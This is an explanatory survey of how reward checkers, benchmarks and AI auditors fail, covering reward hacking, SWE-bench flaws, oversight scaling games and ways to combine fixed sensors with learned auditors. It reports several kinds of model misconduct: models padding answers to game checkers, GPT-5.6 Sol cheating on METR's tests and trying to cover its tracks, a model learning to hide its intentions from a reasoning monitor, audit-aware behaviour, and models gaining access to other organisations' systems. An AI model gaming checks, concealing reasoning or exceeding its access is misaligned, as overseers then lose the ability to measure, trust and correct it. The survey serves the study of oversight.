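However, one trained checker, which gave a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a model more to manipulate. One general-purpose model also worked well as a checker in training, even though simple tricks often fooled it in separate tests. The researchers suspect that the 7-billion-parameter model being trained was too weak to find those tricks, and warn that the hybrid's success may not carry over to stronger systems.

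Models can exploit fixed rules too. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of logic puzzles in which a model should find the general rule behind some examples, but a deterministic checker tests only whether it labels each example correctly. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead, and one did so on up to 74 percent of the hard puzzles. The checker's scores and the models' true performance began to diverge after about 250 steps. Testing each answer on an altered but equivalent puzzle prevented this divergence.

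A model doesn't always exploit a flawed check. In another study in the survey, weak test suites inflated a model's training reward by 8.4 points, but its accuracy on new problems hardly changed and the inflation didn't grow over 800 steps.

### Seven deliberately degraded checkers

These experiments leave open which flaws are dangerous, because researchers usually can't measure the true quality of every output during training. The preprint *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where they can. A small program allows or blocks requests based on ten facts, such as the user's role and where the data would go. A language model must explain each decision by citing the facts that determined it. The ten facts can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a computer can work out exactly which ones determined each decision.

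An exact checker rewards the model for citing all the relevant facts and no others. The researchers also made seven degraded checkers, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each, and used the exact checker to score every explanation. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs, except in the row on random errors:

| Checker | True score after training | Effect |
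|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 | Better explanations |
| Rewards citing enough facts to fix the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 | Padding |
| Rewards citing the relevant facts, ignores extras | 0.692 | Padding |
| Rewards only the right decision | 0.714 | Almost no learning |
| Makes random errors on 5 or 30 percent of facts | 0.821 and 0.641 | Less learning or a decline |
| Confuses similar facts | 0.844 and 0.806 | Little harm |
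| Uses an outdated rule | 0.875 and 0.840 | No clear harm |
| Judge model | 0.865 | No clear harm |

Suppose the program blocks a request because the user is a guest and the destination is external. Citing those two facts is enough to determine the decision, but so is citing all ten. The model learned to cite more facts than necessary, and some of its explanations cited eight when three mattered. In the first run, the flawed checker gave the final explanations a score of 0.940, while their true score was 0.667. The checker that checked only the decision soon gave every explanation full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no difference in reward to learn from.

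Both checkers that the model exploited used fixed, readable rules, while the judge model did no measurable harm. So you can't tell whether a model will exploit a checker just from whether the checker is fixed. The exploited checkers gave extra credit for something the model could easily do. The outdated checker often gave the wrong score, but it usually still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

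The researchers measured that property before training by writing explanations of known quality and counting how often each checker preferred the worse of two. The rate was 50 percent for the checker that looked only at the decision, which is no better than chance, and 21 percent for the first of the padded checkers. The judge model's rate was 9 percent on problems from the training set, and it also tended to score explanations too low. These measurements and a short trial run indicated what kind of failure to expect.

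They didn't predict how large the harm would be. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and models, the first padded checker did harm in all ten runs, but only between 0.017 and 0.096 points, compared with about 0.218 originally. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. No trained model had more than about 4 billion parameters, so it is unknown how much harm a frontier model would do with the same checker.

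### Fuzzing a checker before training

Software engineers look for bugs by feeding a program large numbers of awkward inputs, a method called fuzzing. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a single-author preprint, applies it to the programs that compute rewards. Ray wrote checkers with common mistakes, wrote stricter versions, and ran both on the same wrong answers:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted by the flawed checker | By the strict checker |
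|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83.2% | 0% |
| Requests to other software | 86.9% | 0% |
| Short programs | 55.7% | 0% |

Adding rules to the flawed checker one at a time showed which ones helped. In one run with 120 wrong arithmetic answers, the checker accepted 100 because it took the first number it found. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28. A rule against contradictory answers made no further difference, and comparing numbers exactly brought the count to zero. For short programs, the rules that helped were ignoring printed text and adding hidden tests.

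A simple search that kept the highest-scoring answer templates and varied them found the flaws quickly. On arithmetic, it ended with an average reward of 0.967 from the flawed checker, although only 15.4 percent of its answers were correct according to the strict checker. In another test, two queries were enough to find an exploit in 94 of 100 trials. The search involved no intelligence, so a system doesn't have to be very capable to find such flaws.

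These rates describe mistakes that Ray introduced himself, and a zero covers only the cases he generated. His test of existing software is more informative about real checkers. Math-Verify, one of the rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer. On the ordinary answers in Huang and colleagues' study, Math-Verify had almost never accepted a wrong one. Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to accuracy on answers chosen to get past the checker.

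Strictness also has drawbacks. A stricter mathematical checker accepted none of those 60 answers, but it could process only 76 of the 100 test cases, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. A third program accepted none of 80 faulty requests only because it couldn't process any of them. A low false-pass rate therefore means little unless we also know what share of inputs the checker could process.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

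Developers also use fixed checks to choose between models and to report progress. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 software repairs, was a standard choice until February 2026. To create it, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and removed those judged faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that this screening was not enough.

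The new audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark.

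GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included information recalled from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies over as many as 15 turns per problem. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems, which showed that it had been trained on them.

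The test suite couldn't have detected that it was rejecting correct repairs or accepting memorised ones. It has no record of which rejections are mistaken, and a memorised repair passes just as an original one does. One model's repeated failures showed engineers which tests to assess, and another model's reasoning revealed the memorisation.

The choice of problems also shaped the result. OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, which makes false alarms easier to find than false passes. A problem whose test accepts bad repairs would usually look easy, so this audit would tend to miss it.

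OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent of the set.

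In this audit, the engineers reported tests that accepted incomplete work in 9.4 percent of all tasks, while the review with AI agents found them in 4.1 percent. The best model had a pass rate of 80.3 percent, which means it failed about 144 tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents and researcher had identified as broken, and those passes are little evidence of its ability.

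### Passing code that maintainers would reject

METR's study of AI-written repairs, described earlier, looked for false passes, which an audit of failed problems would miss. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests* reports that maintainers would have rejected between half and two thirds of the passing repairs, depending on the model.

In this study, the evaluators who noticed the gap were the software's maintainers. They knew what the project needed, and the tests covered only part of that. The study doesn't show that training against tests caused the gap. An agent that had never trained on a test could also write a repair that passes the tests but breaks something else.

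### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of counting cheating

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of an evaluation that METR (2026) ran in June. The evaluation had more than 100 software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. It exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The estimate then depended mostly on how METR counted those attempts:

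| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

All three estimates have problems. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out discards data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. R&D World gives the resulting confidence interval as 13 to 11,400 hours and quotes METR as saying that none of the three numbers is a robust measurement.

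The task scores alone would have produced the largest estimate. METR's evaluators detected the cheating separately, and OpenAI had given them access to the model's unedited reasoning. Any cheating they missed would still count as success, even in the lowest estimate. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post, because it drew on sensitive information.)

### Inspecting, repairing and withholding a check

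A defender of fixed checks can accept all these cases and reply that they show the method working, because people could read the rules, find the faults and fix them. Once a rule requires an exact return value, a system can no longer pass by printing the expected text. By contrast, nobody can confirm that a repair to a judge model worked by reading its weights. Developers can also keep some checks out of training so that a system can't learn their flaws.

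There is fairly good evidence that exploitable checks can be repaired. Gupta and Joshi report that tightening the scripts that grade AI agents reduced exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering success on the tasks. In another study, an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Repairs to a judge model held up less well. Training it to reject the tricks that had fooled it prevented collapse in the experiments, but a new search found other tricks that worked 8.75 to 31 percent of the time.

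Inspecting a check is a less dependable way to find its faults. Three experts had reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified, but for 28.5 percent of sampled problems, a program that kept revising its attempts found a repair that was known to be wrong and still passed the tests. Readable rules let people confirm a fault they suspect, but reading them doesn't reliably reveal what is missing. Having language models write better tests isn't an easy solution either, because in the same study, 61.9 percent of the tests they wrote for this purpose were defective and rejected the correct solution.

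Keeping a check out of training is hard. SWE-bench Verified leaked because its problems came from public software that many companies train on. A private check can also lose value without leaking, because developers use its results to decide which version of a model to keep. Suppose 20 versions each have a true pass rate of 80 percent. On a 500-task check, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 83 percent on average, and the developer will see a three-point gain that isn't real. Testing the chosen version once on new tasks would remove this error.

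Testing a system on new tasks doesn't always reveal habits it learned from an old check. Arunkumar and colleagues gave their padding model real access rules that it had never seen, and scored its explanations with an exact checker. It still cited nearly every fact, but it got the highest overall score of any model. It scored 0.779 and the untrained model scored 0.728, a difference within the margin of error. Because of how the real rules were written, citing everything lowered the combined score only slightly. The share of its cited facts that mattered, which was reported separately, tied for the lowest, and counting the citations would have revealed the habit.

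## Whether smarter auditors do better

In the training experiments, GPT-4o's grades revealed that a trained checker was rewarding gibberish, and in METR's study the maintainers found faults that the tests had missed. GPT-4o and the maintainers had abilities that the checks lacked, which suggests using more capable auditors for capable systems. The strongest version of this idea is that intelligence is both necessary and sufficient for a good audit, so weaker auditors fail and stronger ones succeed. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which language models of different strengths judge one another.

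### Guards and Houdinis

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference, measured how oversight depends on the capability gap. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to stop the other, the Houdini, from getting away with something. Each model received two Elo ratings, of the kind chess players have, one for playing Guard and one for playing Houdini. If these ratings are G for the Guard and H for its opponent, the Guard wins with probability

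p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard has an even chance of beating an opponent with the same rating, and wins about 9 percent of the time against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

| Game | The Guard's task | As general ability rises | Success at a general gap of 400 points |
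|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Vote out a hidden killer | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50 percent.

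These success rates are calculated from lines fitted to the results. They also assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. If the target is 500 general points above the first Guard and 300 points above it in the game, a direct check succeeds 15 percent of the time. Adding a model halfway between them in general ability splits the check into two steps. If each point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings, the Houdini is only 50 points ahead at each step, so each step succeeds 43 percent of the time. Both steps have to succeed, which happens 18 percent of the time. With three steps, the overall chance falls to 16 percent.

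More capable Guards generally did better in the study, and Guards had little chance against much more capable Houdinis. This supports the view that an auditor's intelligence matters, though how much depends on the game. In Backdoor Code, a hidden fault had to pass the program's original tests, produce a wrong output on an input the Houdini chose, and escape the Guard's notice. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their faults met the first two conditions. Among the faults that met both, those from stronger Houdinis were no more likely to escape the Guard's notice.

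Engels and colleagues first tried their method on a much simpler game. Two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. Ratings rose with general ability until the models found the winning strategy, and then levelled off. The strategy is to go first and say 1, then answer each move so that the two moves add up to five, which brings the count to 6, 11, 16 and finally 21. A player who follows this fixed rule beats any opponent, however intelligent, because the rule has a winning reply to every move.

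None of the Guards in the four main games was a fixed check, so the success rates don't show how well a fixed check would perform. The models deceived one another only because the researchers told them to. Many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a human programmer.

### How many expert labels a weaker judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024), a peer-reviewed conference paper, gives a mathematical result that describes more precisely how weak judges fall short. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a new model's answers are correct. Expert labels are reliable but expensive, so the developer has a cheaper but biased judge model grade a huge number of answers and has experts grade a small random sample of them. The sample shows how far off the judge's average is, and the developer subtracts that error.

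The number of expert labels a judge can save depends on r, the correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. Any unbiased method needs at least a fraction 1 − r² of the expert labels the developer would need without a judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that r² is at most 1/2 when the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is correct. Such a judge can therefore save at most half of the expert labels, however many answers it grades.

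The saving can be much smaller. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 answers are correct, and three judges each agree with the experts on 900 of the 1,000:

| Judge | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Labels needed in place of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes only false alarms | 100 | 0 | 556 |
| Makes both errors equally often | 50 | 50 | 802 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |

All three could advertise 90 percent agreement with experts, but the last is worthless.

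Using a weaker judge without any expert labels can rank a better model below a worse one. Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 10 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, A scores 90 but B scores only 85, because B disagrees with more of the judge's wrong answers. Real models don't overlap this neatly, but Dorner and colleagues found that judging with Llama-3-70B badly distorted the ranking of the ten best models on a test of general knowledge.

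The theorem applies only to estimates that are right on average and samples that experts draw uniformly at random. It also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as giving one. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit rises, and the judge may save up to three quarters of the labels. In the main experiments, savings above one half appeared only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B.

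The proof, however, concerns how often the evaluator is right, not how intelligent it is, so it applies equally to crowdworkers and fixed checks. The verifier for greatest common divisors is always right about the answers it accepts and needs no expert labels to correct it. The theorem therefore supports requiring an accurate auditor. That means requiring a capable one only on tasks where the easiest known way to judge an answer is to work it out.

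### Weaker auditors with better evidence or training

A weak auditor can also be more accurate when it has more information. In 2025, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o monitor a stronger reasoning model as it worked on programming tasks. The stronger model wrote out its reasoning before acting, and this often included explicit plans to cheat the tests. GPT-4o caught far more reward hacking when it could read this reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. Because the stronger model had described the trick in plain English, GPT-4o didn't need to be able to invent it or find it in the code.

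This is the clearest evidence that a learned auditor can work even when it is weaker than the system it audits. But the auditor depends on the system to keep writing down what it is doing. When the researchers trained a model against a monitor that penalised suspicious reasoning, the model learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and kept cheating. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitoring written reasoning had become less reliable for GPT-6 Astra. A weak auditor that works on one generation of models may therefore fail on the next.

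Training an auditor for one job can also make up for a lack of general ability. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for overseeing AI, trained a model to describe what makes a particular neuron, one of the small units inside a language model, become active. A description might be "fires on dates in the Middle Ages". To score a description, another model uses it to predict how active the neuron will be on various texts, and software compares the predictions with the neuron's real activity. Transluce trained its model, which has 8 billion parameters, on the best-scoring descriptions. The trained model wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, which is probably at least ten times larger.

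This worked because a good description is hard to find but fairly easy to test, so the researchers could produce as much training data as they wanted. An explainer could still score well without helping people, by learning to write descriptions that suit the predicting model. Describing neurons is also a narrow task. The result shows that ability at one auditing task can improve independently of general capability, but a developer would still need a way to score every other one.

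### Harder mistakes to find

More capable language models are better judges on average. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each judge solutions from all 15 without an answer key. Models that solved more problems were usually better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

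The advantage depended on how hard the problem was. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with ability. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 65 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. Guessing gives 50 percent, so 65 percent corresponds to a J of only 0.3. In the other two subjects, ability made almost no difference on hard problems.

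The judges' written explanations suggest a cause. Many judges solved the problem themselves and compared the results, but on hard problems they often got it wrong. When judges rejected correct solutions, 39.1 percent of their explanations contained a mistake in their own solution. Premise 3 of the *Charmides* holds for these judges, because they could tell whether an answer was right only by practising the same art, which here meant solving the problem.

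The strength of the audited model mattered even more. On the same mathematical problems, Qwen2.5-72B passed 32 percent of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but 83 percent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make visible slips, while a strong model may overlook one case early and then reason carefully from there, so the whole solution looks sound. The pattern persisted when the researchers repeated their tests with Qwen3-235B, a far larger model.

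Zhou and colleagues also used judges as filters, keeping only the solutions that a judge accepted. GPT-4o did little better than Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, when the solutions came from strong models or when the problems were very easy or very hard. In these situations, either filter raised the share of correct solutions by about 10 percentage points at most. A current model would surely catch more of these errors than GPT-4o, which is now old. But the systems that need auditing have also improved, and their mistakes have probably become harder to find.

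The researchers relied mainly on Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, to determine which solutions were correct. Math-Verify can't solve any of the problems, but it had the answer key, which helped more than the ability of any of these judges.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A strong judge may also miss an error because it would have made the same one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models fail together. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 81 questions and both wrong on about one, so their results would match on 82. If both actually fail on the same 7 questions, they match on 94. A simple measure of similarity is the extra agreement divided by the most there could have been:

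(0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67.

The measure in the study refines this by counting whether the models chose the same wrong answer and how confident they were.

The overlap makes a second auditor much less useful. If the two models were auditors that each missed 10 percent of faults, and their errors were independent, 1 percent of faults would get past both. With the overlap in the example, 7 percent would, so the second auditor would catch only 3 of every 10 faults that the first missed.

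Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51 percent.

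Larger judges from the Qwen and Llama families showed less of this bias than small ones, so capability helps. But Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, the strongest available auditor for a leading model may be the most likely to share its blind spots. A weaker auditor with different errors could then be the better choice. The study also found that in training, a strong model learned more from a weak supervisor's labels when the two models differed more.

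Other biases survive in capable judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve, such as favouring an answer for its length or position, and found that strong models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several. Developers can correct some of this afterwards. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes adjusting a judge's stated confidence so that it is accurate within many groups of answers at once. If a judge puts the chance that people will prefer an answer at 80 percent, people should prefer it about 80 percent of the time, including when the answer comes from the judge's own model family. The adjustment reduced bias and made the judge's predictions more accurate. But it fits the judge to people's preferences, so it can't remove an error that those people share.

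### People who defer to the system

Developers might hope to avoid shared errors by pairing a person with an AI system. *Confirmation bias* tested a simple version of this with 192 people and a language model from 2023. Each person answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

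The participants were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent of the time after questioning the model. They would have done significantly better by accepting its answer every time, which would have scored 75 percent (p = 0.007). The conversations did help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. But they still moved towards its wrong answers, which is a serious fault in an evaluator.

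Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, but not significantly better overall, and their stated probabilities were less accurate. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching online, even when the answers were wrong.

In some earlier experiments, people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. The researchers reanalysed one of these experiments and concluded that the participants had probably helped by knowing things the model didn't. That advantage will shrink as models learn more. The researchers also cite a review of 106 experiments, in which teams of people and AI systems did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI system was better than the people, the team usually did worse than the system.

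These results are a problem for iterated amplification, which assumes that a person with AI assistants will be smarter than the system being trained. A person with a capable assistant is better informed but may still be unable to tell when the assistant is wrong. The participants were novices with about seven minutes per question, so trained auditors might do better. But trained auditors might also trust the system more, because being hired to evaluate it suggests that it is impressive.

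### What automated alignment audits can establish

Alignment audits demand the most intelligence from an auditor, because they look for harmful goals or behaviour that nobody has yet described precisely. Developers increasingly automate these audits. An AI investigator holds many conversations with the audited model and tries to get it to misbehave, while a judge model picks out the worst replies.

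Transluce used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a judge model, to train investigators that search for conversations in which models behave badly. The investigators found cases in which models encouraged self-harm, became angry with the user or reinforced delusions. Finding such a conversation among millions of possibilities is hard, but a person can read the model's reply and see what is wrong with it. The findings are therefore just as convincing when the investigator is very capable, or even untrustworthy.

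Knowing what such an audit has missed is much harder. One way to estimate this is to train models with hidden faults and count how many the auditor finds. The blue team in the UK AI Security Institute's game did badly on a test of this kind. Even an auditor that found the hidden fault in every test model, if there were only 20, could still be missing about one fault in seven (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). That estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones. A developer that reports its audits are reliable should therefore state how many planted faults the auditors faced, who designed them, and whether the models were trying to hide them.

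A capable model may also recognise an audit and behave well until it is over. A stronger investigator could help by making its conversations more realistic. But training the model against the investigator's findings carries the same risk as training against any other check.

### Failures that nobody specified

A more capable auditor mainly adds the chance of noticing a failure that nobody specified. In the hospital's 1,000-step plan, step 412 might take the pagers out of service on the same night that step 655 disconnects the telephones. Each step could pass every rule on its own, but an auditor that understands what hospitals use pagers for might see that doctors would be unreachable. A fixed check can prevent some failures that its designers didn't foresee, for instance by blocking every action that isn't on an approved list, but it can't recognise that a permitted combination is dangerous.

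Once the auditor has pointed out the two steps, a person can look them up and confirm the problem, so it doesn't matter much whether the auditor is trustworthy. If the auditor reports nothing, the person has no specific claim to check. The plan may be safe, the auditor may have overlooked the danger for the same reason the planner did, or the auditor may even have an incentive not to report it.

People have to audit the auditor to tell these apart, which leads back to the regress of trust described earlier. A small, specialised auditor may be easier to trust, because smaller models seem less likely to develop goals or habits that nobody intended. But it has less knowledge of hospitals, so it is less likely to notice the pagers.

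## Using fixed sensors and learned auditors together

A fixed check could have caught the problem with the pagers, but only if someone had thought of the right rule beforehand. A sensor could count the working ways to reach a doctor at each step of the hospital's plan, and a rule could reject any step that brings the count to zero. The planner could not change that verdict with an explanation, however fluent.

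Fixed sensors and learned auditors can each make up for a weakness of the other. Arguments don't affect a fixed sensor, and its designers can list much of what it leaves out because they chose what it measures. A learned auditor can judge cases that no rule covers, but a capable system may persuade it to make the wrong judgment. If the two miss different failures, using both will catch more than using either alone.

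### How many failures get past both

Suppose a sensor catches 40 percent of failures, an auditor catches 80 percent, and people reject whatever either one flags. If their misses are independent, 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 percent of failures get past both. If the auditor catches every failure the sensor does, 20 percent get past both and the sensor adds nothing, because an added monitor helps only when it can tell apart cases that the others can't. In the best case, the sensor catches every failure the auditor misses, so no failures get past both.

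Now suppose the audited system learns to fool the auditor, which then catches only 10 percent of failures:

| Arrangement | Missed when the auditor works | Missed when the system fools it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor alone | 20% | 90% |
| Either can reject, independent misses | 12% | 54% |
| Either can reject, complete overlap | 20% | 60% |
| Both must agree to reject, independent misses | 68% | 96% |

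Adding the sensor helps most when the system fools the auditor. In that case, it lowers the miss rate by 36 percentage points if the sensor's and auditor's misses are independent, and by 30 points if they overlap completely. While the auditor works, the sensor lowers the miss rate by 8 points if the misses are independent and not at all if they overlap completely. If one system in ten can fool the auditor, the auditor alone misses 27 percent of failures on average. Adding the sensor reduces this to 16 percent with independent misses and 24 percent with complete overlap.

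These gains disappear if the auditor can overrule the sensor. A system that can fool the auditor can also persuade it that whatever triggered the sensor is harmless, and the miss rate goes back to 90 percent. The sensor's warnings therefore need to block the action directly or go to someone the system hasn't fooled.

The sensor's 40 percent isn't guaranteed either. A system that can't argue with a sensor may still choose a kind of failure the sensor doesn't measure. A network log and a language model probably have less in common than two language models with correlated errors, but someone still has to test whether their errors are independent.

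### What the extra alarms cost

Rejecting every run that either evaluator flags also combines their false alarms. If the sensor wrongly flags 1 percent of good runs and the auditor wrongly flags 5 percent, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag 5.95 percent.

That may sound tolerable, but serious failures can be extremely rare. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. With the error rates above and an auditor that works, a search for six such runs would go like this on average:

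| Arrangement | Bad runs caught, out of 6 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor alone | 2.4 | 1,410 |
| Auditor alone | 4.8 | 7,050 |
| Either flags the run | 5.3 | 8,390 |
| Both flag the run | 1.9 | 70 |

If a person needs five minutes to dismiss each false alarm, the third arrangement takes about 700 hours of review to find five bad runs. The combined false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 27,000 for half of its alarms to be real.

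A sensor that catches few failures is still worth adding if it almost never raises a false alarm. Frequent false alarms may make matters worse, because people who have dismissed many alarms are likely to dismiss the next one too, even if it is real.

### A rule that can veto

In the simplest arrangement, the fixed check's result is final on any question it can decide. The preprint *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) applied such a check to investment orders that language models proposed. Its imaginary broker charges $2.50 for every $1,000, or part of $1,000, in an order, so splitting a $900 order into two $450 orders raises the fee from $2.50 to $5. The check rejects any split that raises the fee, along with orders that exceed the available cash or break other stated limits.

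Two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, each attempted 24 awkward scenarios three times. GPT-5.5's orders passed every check in 60 percent of runs, and Opus 4.8's in 53 percent. Explaining the rules in the prompt made little difference (58 and 57 percent). When ordinary code did the fee arithmetic, the pass rates rose to 100 and 99 percent. So a fixed component can prevent errors as well as catch them, by taking over the part of the task that has an exact answer.

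A grader that scores only the overall choice can miss what such a check catches. Barbieri and colleagues scripted an adviser to imitate a reference portfolio. It agreed with the reference 94 percent of the time but broke a rule in 42 percent of its runs.

A fixed checker is less reliable for approving outputs than for vetoing them. In a small test by its developer, which has not been peer-reviewed, a rule-based citation checker gave each source 100 points and subtracted penalties for age, suspicious web domains and certain words. It rejected any source that scored below a threshold. In a run with about 48 genuine citations and 52 fabricated ones, the checker rejected 19, all of them fabricated. It accepted the other 33 fabrications, so 41 percent of the 81 citations it accepted were fake. Most of the fabrications it caught had obvious signs such as conspiracy vocabulary, while invented health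 claims in sober language often passed.

The developer wrote both the rules and the fabrications, so the test is weak evidence of performance on real citations. Still, it shows why a checker should not approve a citation merely because it passed the rules. The checker can return a third verdict, "unresolved", and pass unresolved citations to a learned auditor with a narrower question, such as whether a particular passage supports a particular claim.

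### A cheap check that calls in an expensive one

People can also use a light check to decide which cases should get a more resource-intensive one, such as a careful human review. The preprint *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) develops such a policy. The light check gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The policy accepts answers above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one and sends the rest to the more resource-intensive check.

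If the score is an accurate probability p that the answer is correct, the thresholds can be calculated from the loss assigned to each outcome. Suppose the loss is 1 for running an expensive check, 10 for accepting a wrong answer and 4 for rejecting a correct one. Accepting then has an expected loss of 10(1 − p), which is below 1 when p is above 0.9. Rejecting has an expected loss of 4p, which is below 1 when p is below 0.25. Answers with p between 0.25 and 0.9 should go to the expensive check.

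Real scores are rarely accurate probabilities, so the policy adjusts its thresholds as it goes. Suppose it aims to accept no more than 15 percent of wrong answers. Whenever the resource-intensive check finds a wrong answer, the upper threshold rises by 0.85 of a step if the answer scored above it and falls by 0.15 of a step if not. These movements balance when 15 percent of wrong answers score above the threshold.

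This works only if the thorough check sometimes examines answers that the policy would otherwise have accepted or rejected without it, so the policy picks some of them at random. Otherwise, if the quick check began accepting everything, there would be no evidence that it had failed. In the citation test, examining a random 10 of the 81 accepted citations would have had a more than 99 percent chance of exposing at least one fake.

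The researchers tested the policy on small sudoku puzzles, which a language model solved one digit at a time:

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive check at every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Target error rates of 1 percent | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Target error rates of 10 percent | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

The policy reduced the number of high-compute checks by less when the low-compute check was less decisive. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, it solved 60 percent of problems with 2 high-compute checks per problem, compared with 63.5 percent with 2.8 checks per problem.

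Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error rates stay near their targets even if the questions depend on earlier verdicts, so the proof covers a system that adapts. But the proof makes a large allowance for chance. If the policy examines one in ten of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject, then after 1,000 wrong answers the proved limit on the error rate is still more than 30 percentage points above the target, at 95 percent confidence. In the experiments, the rates settled close to the target.

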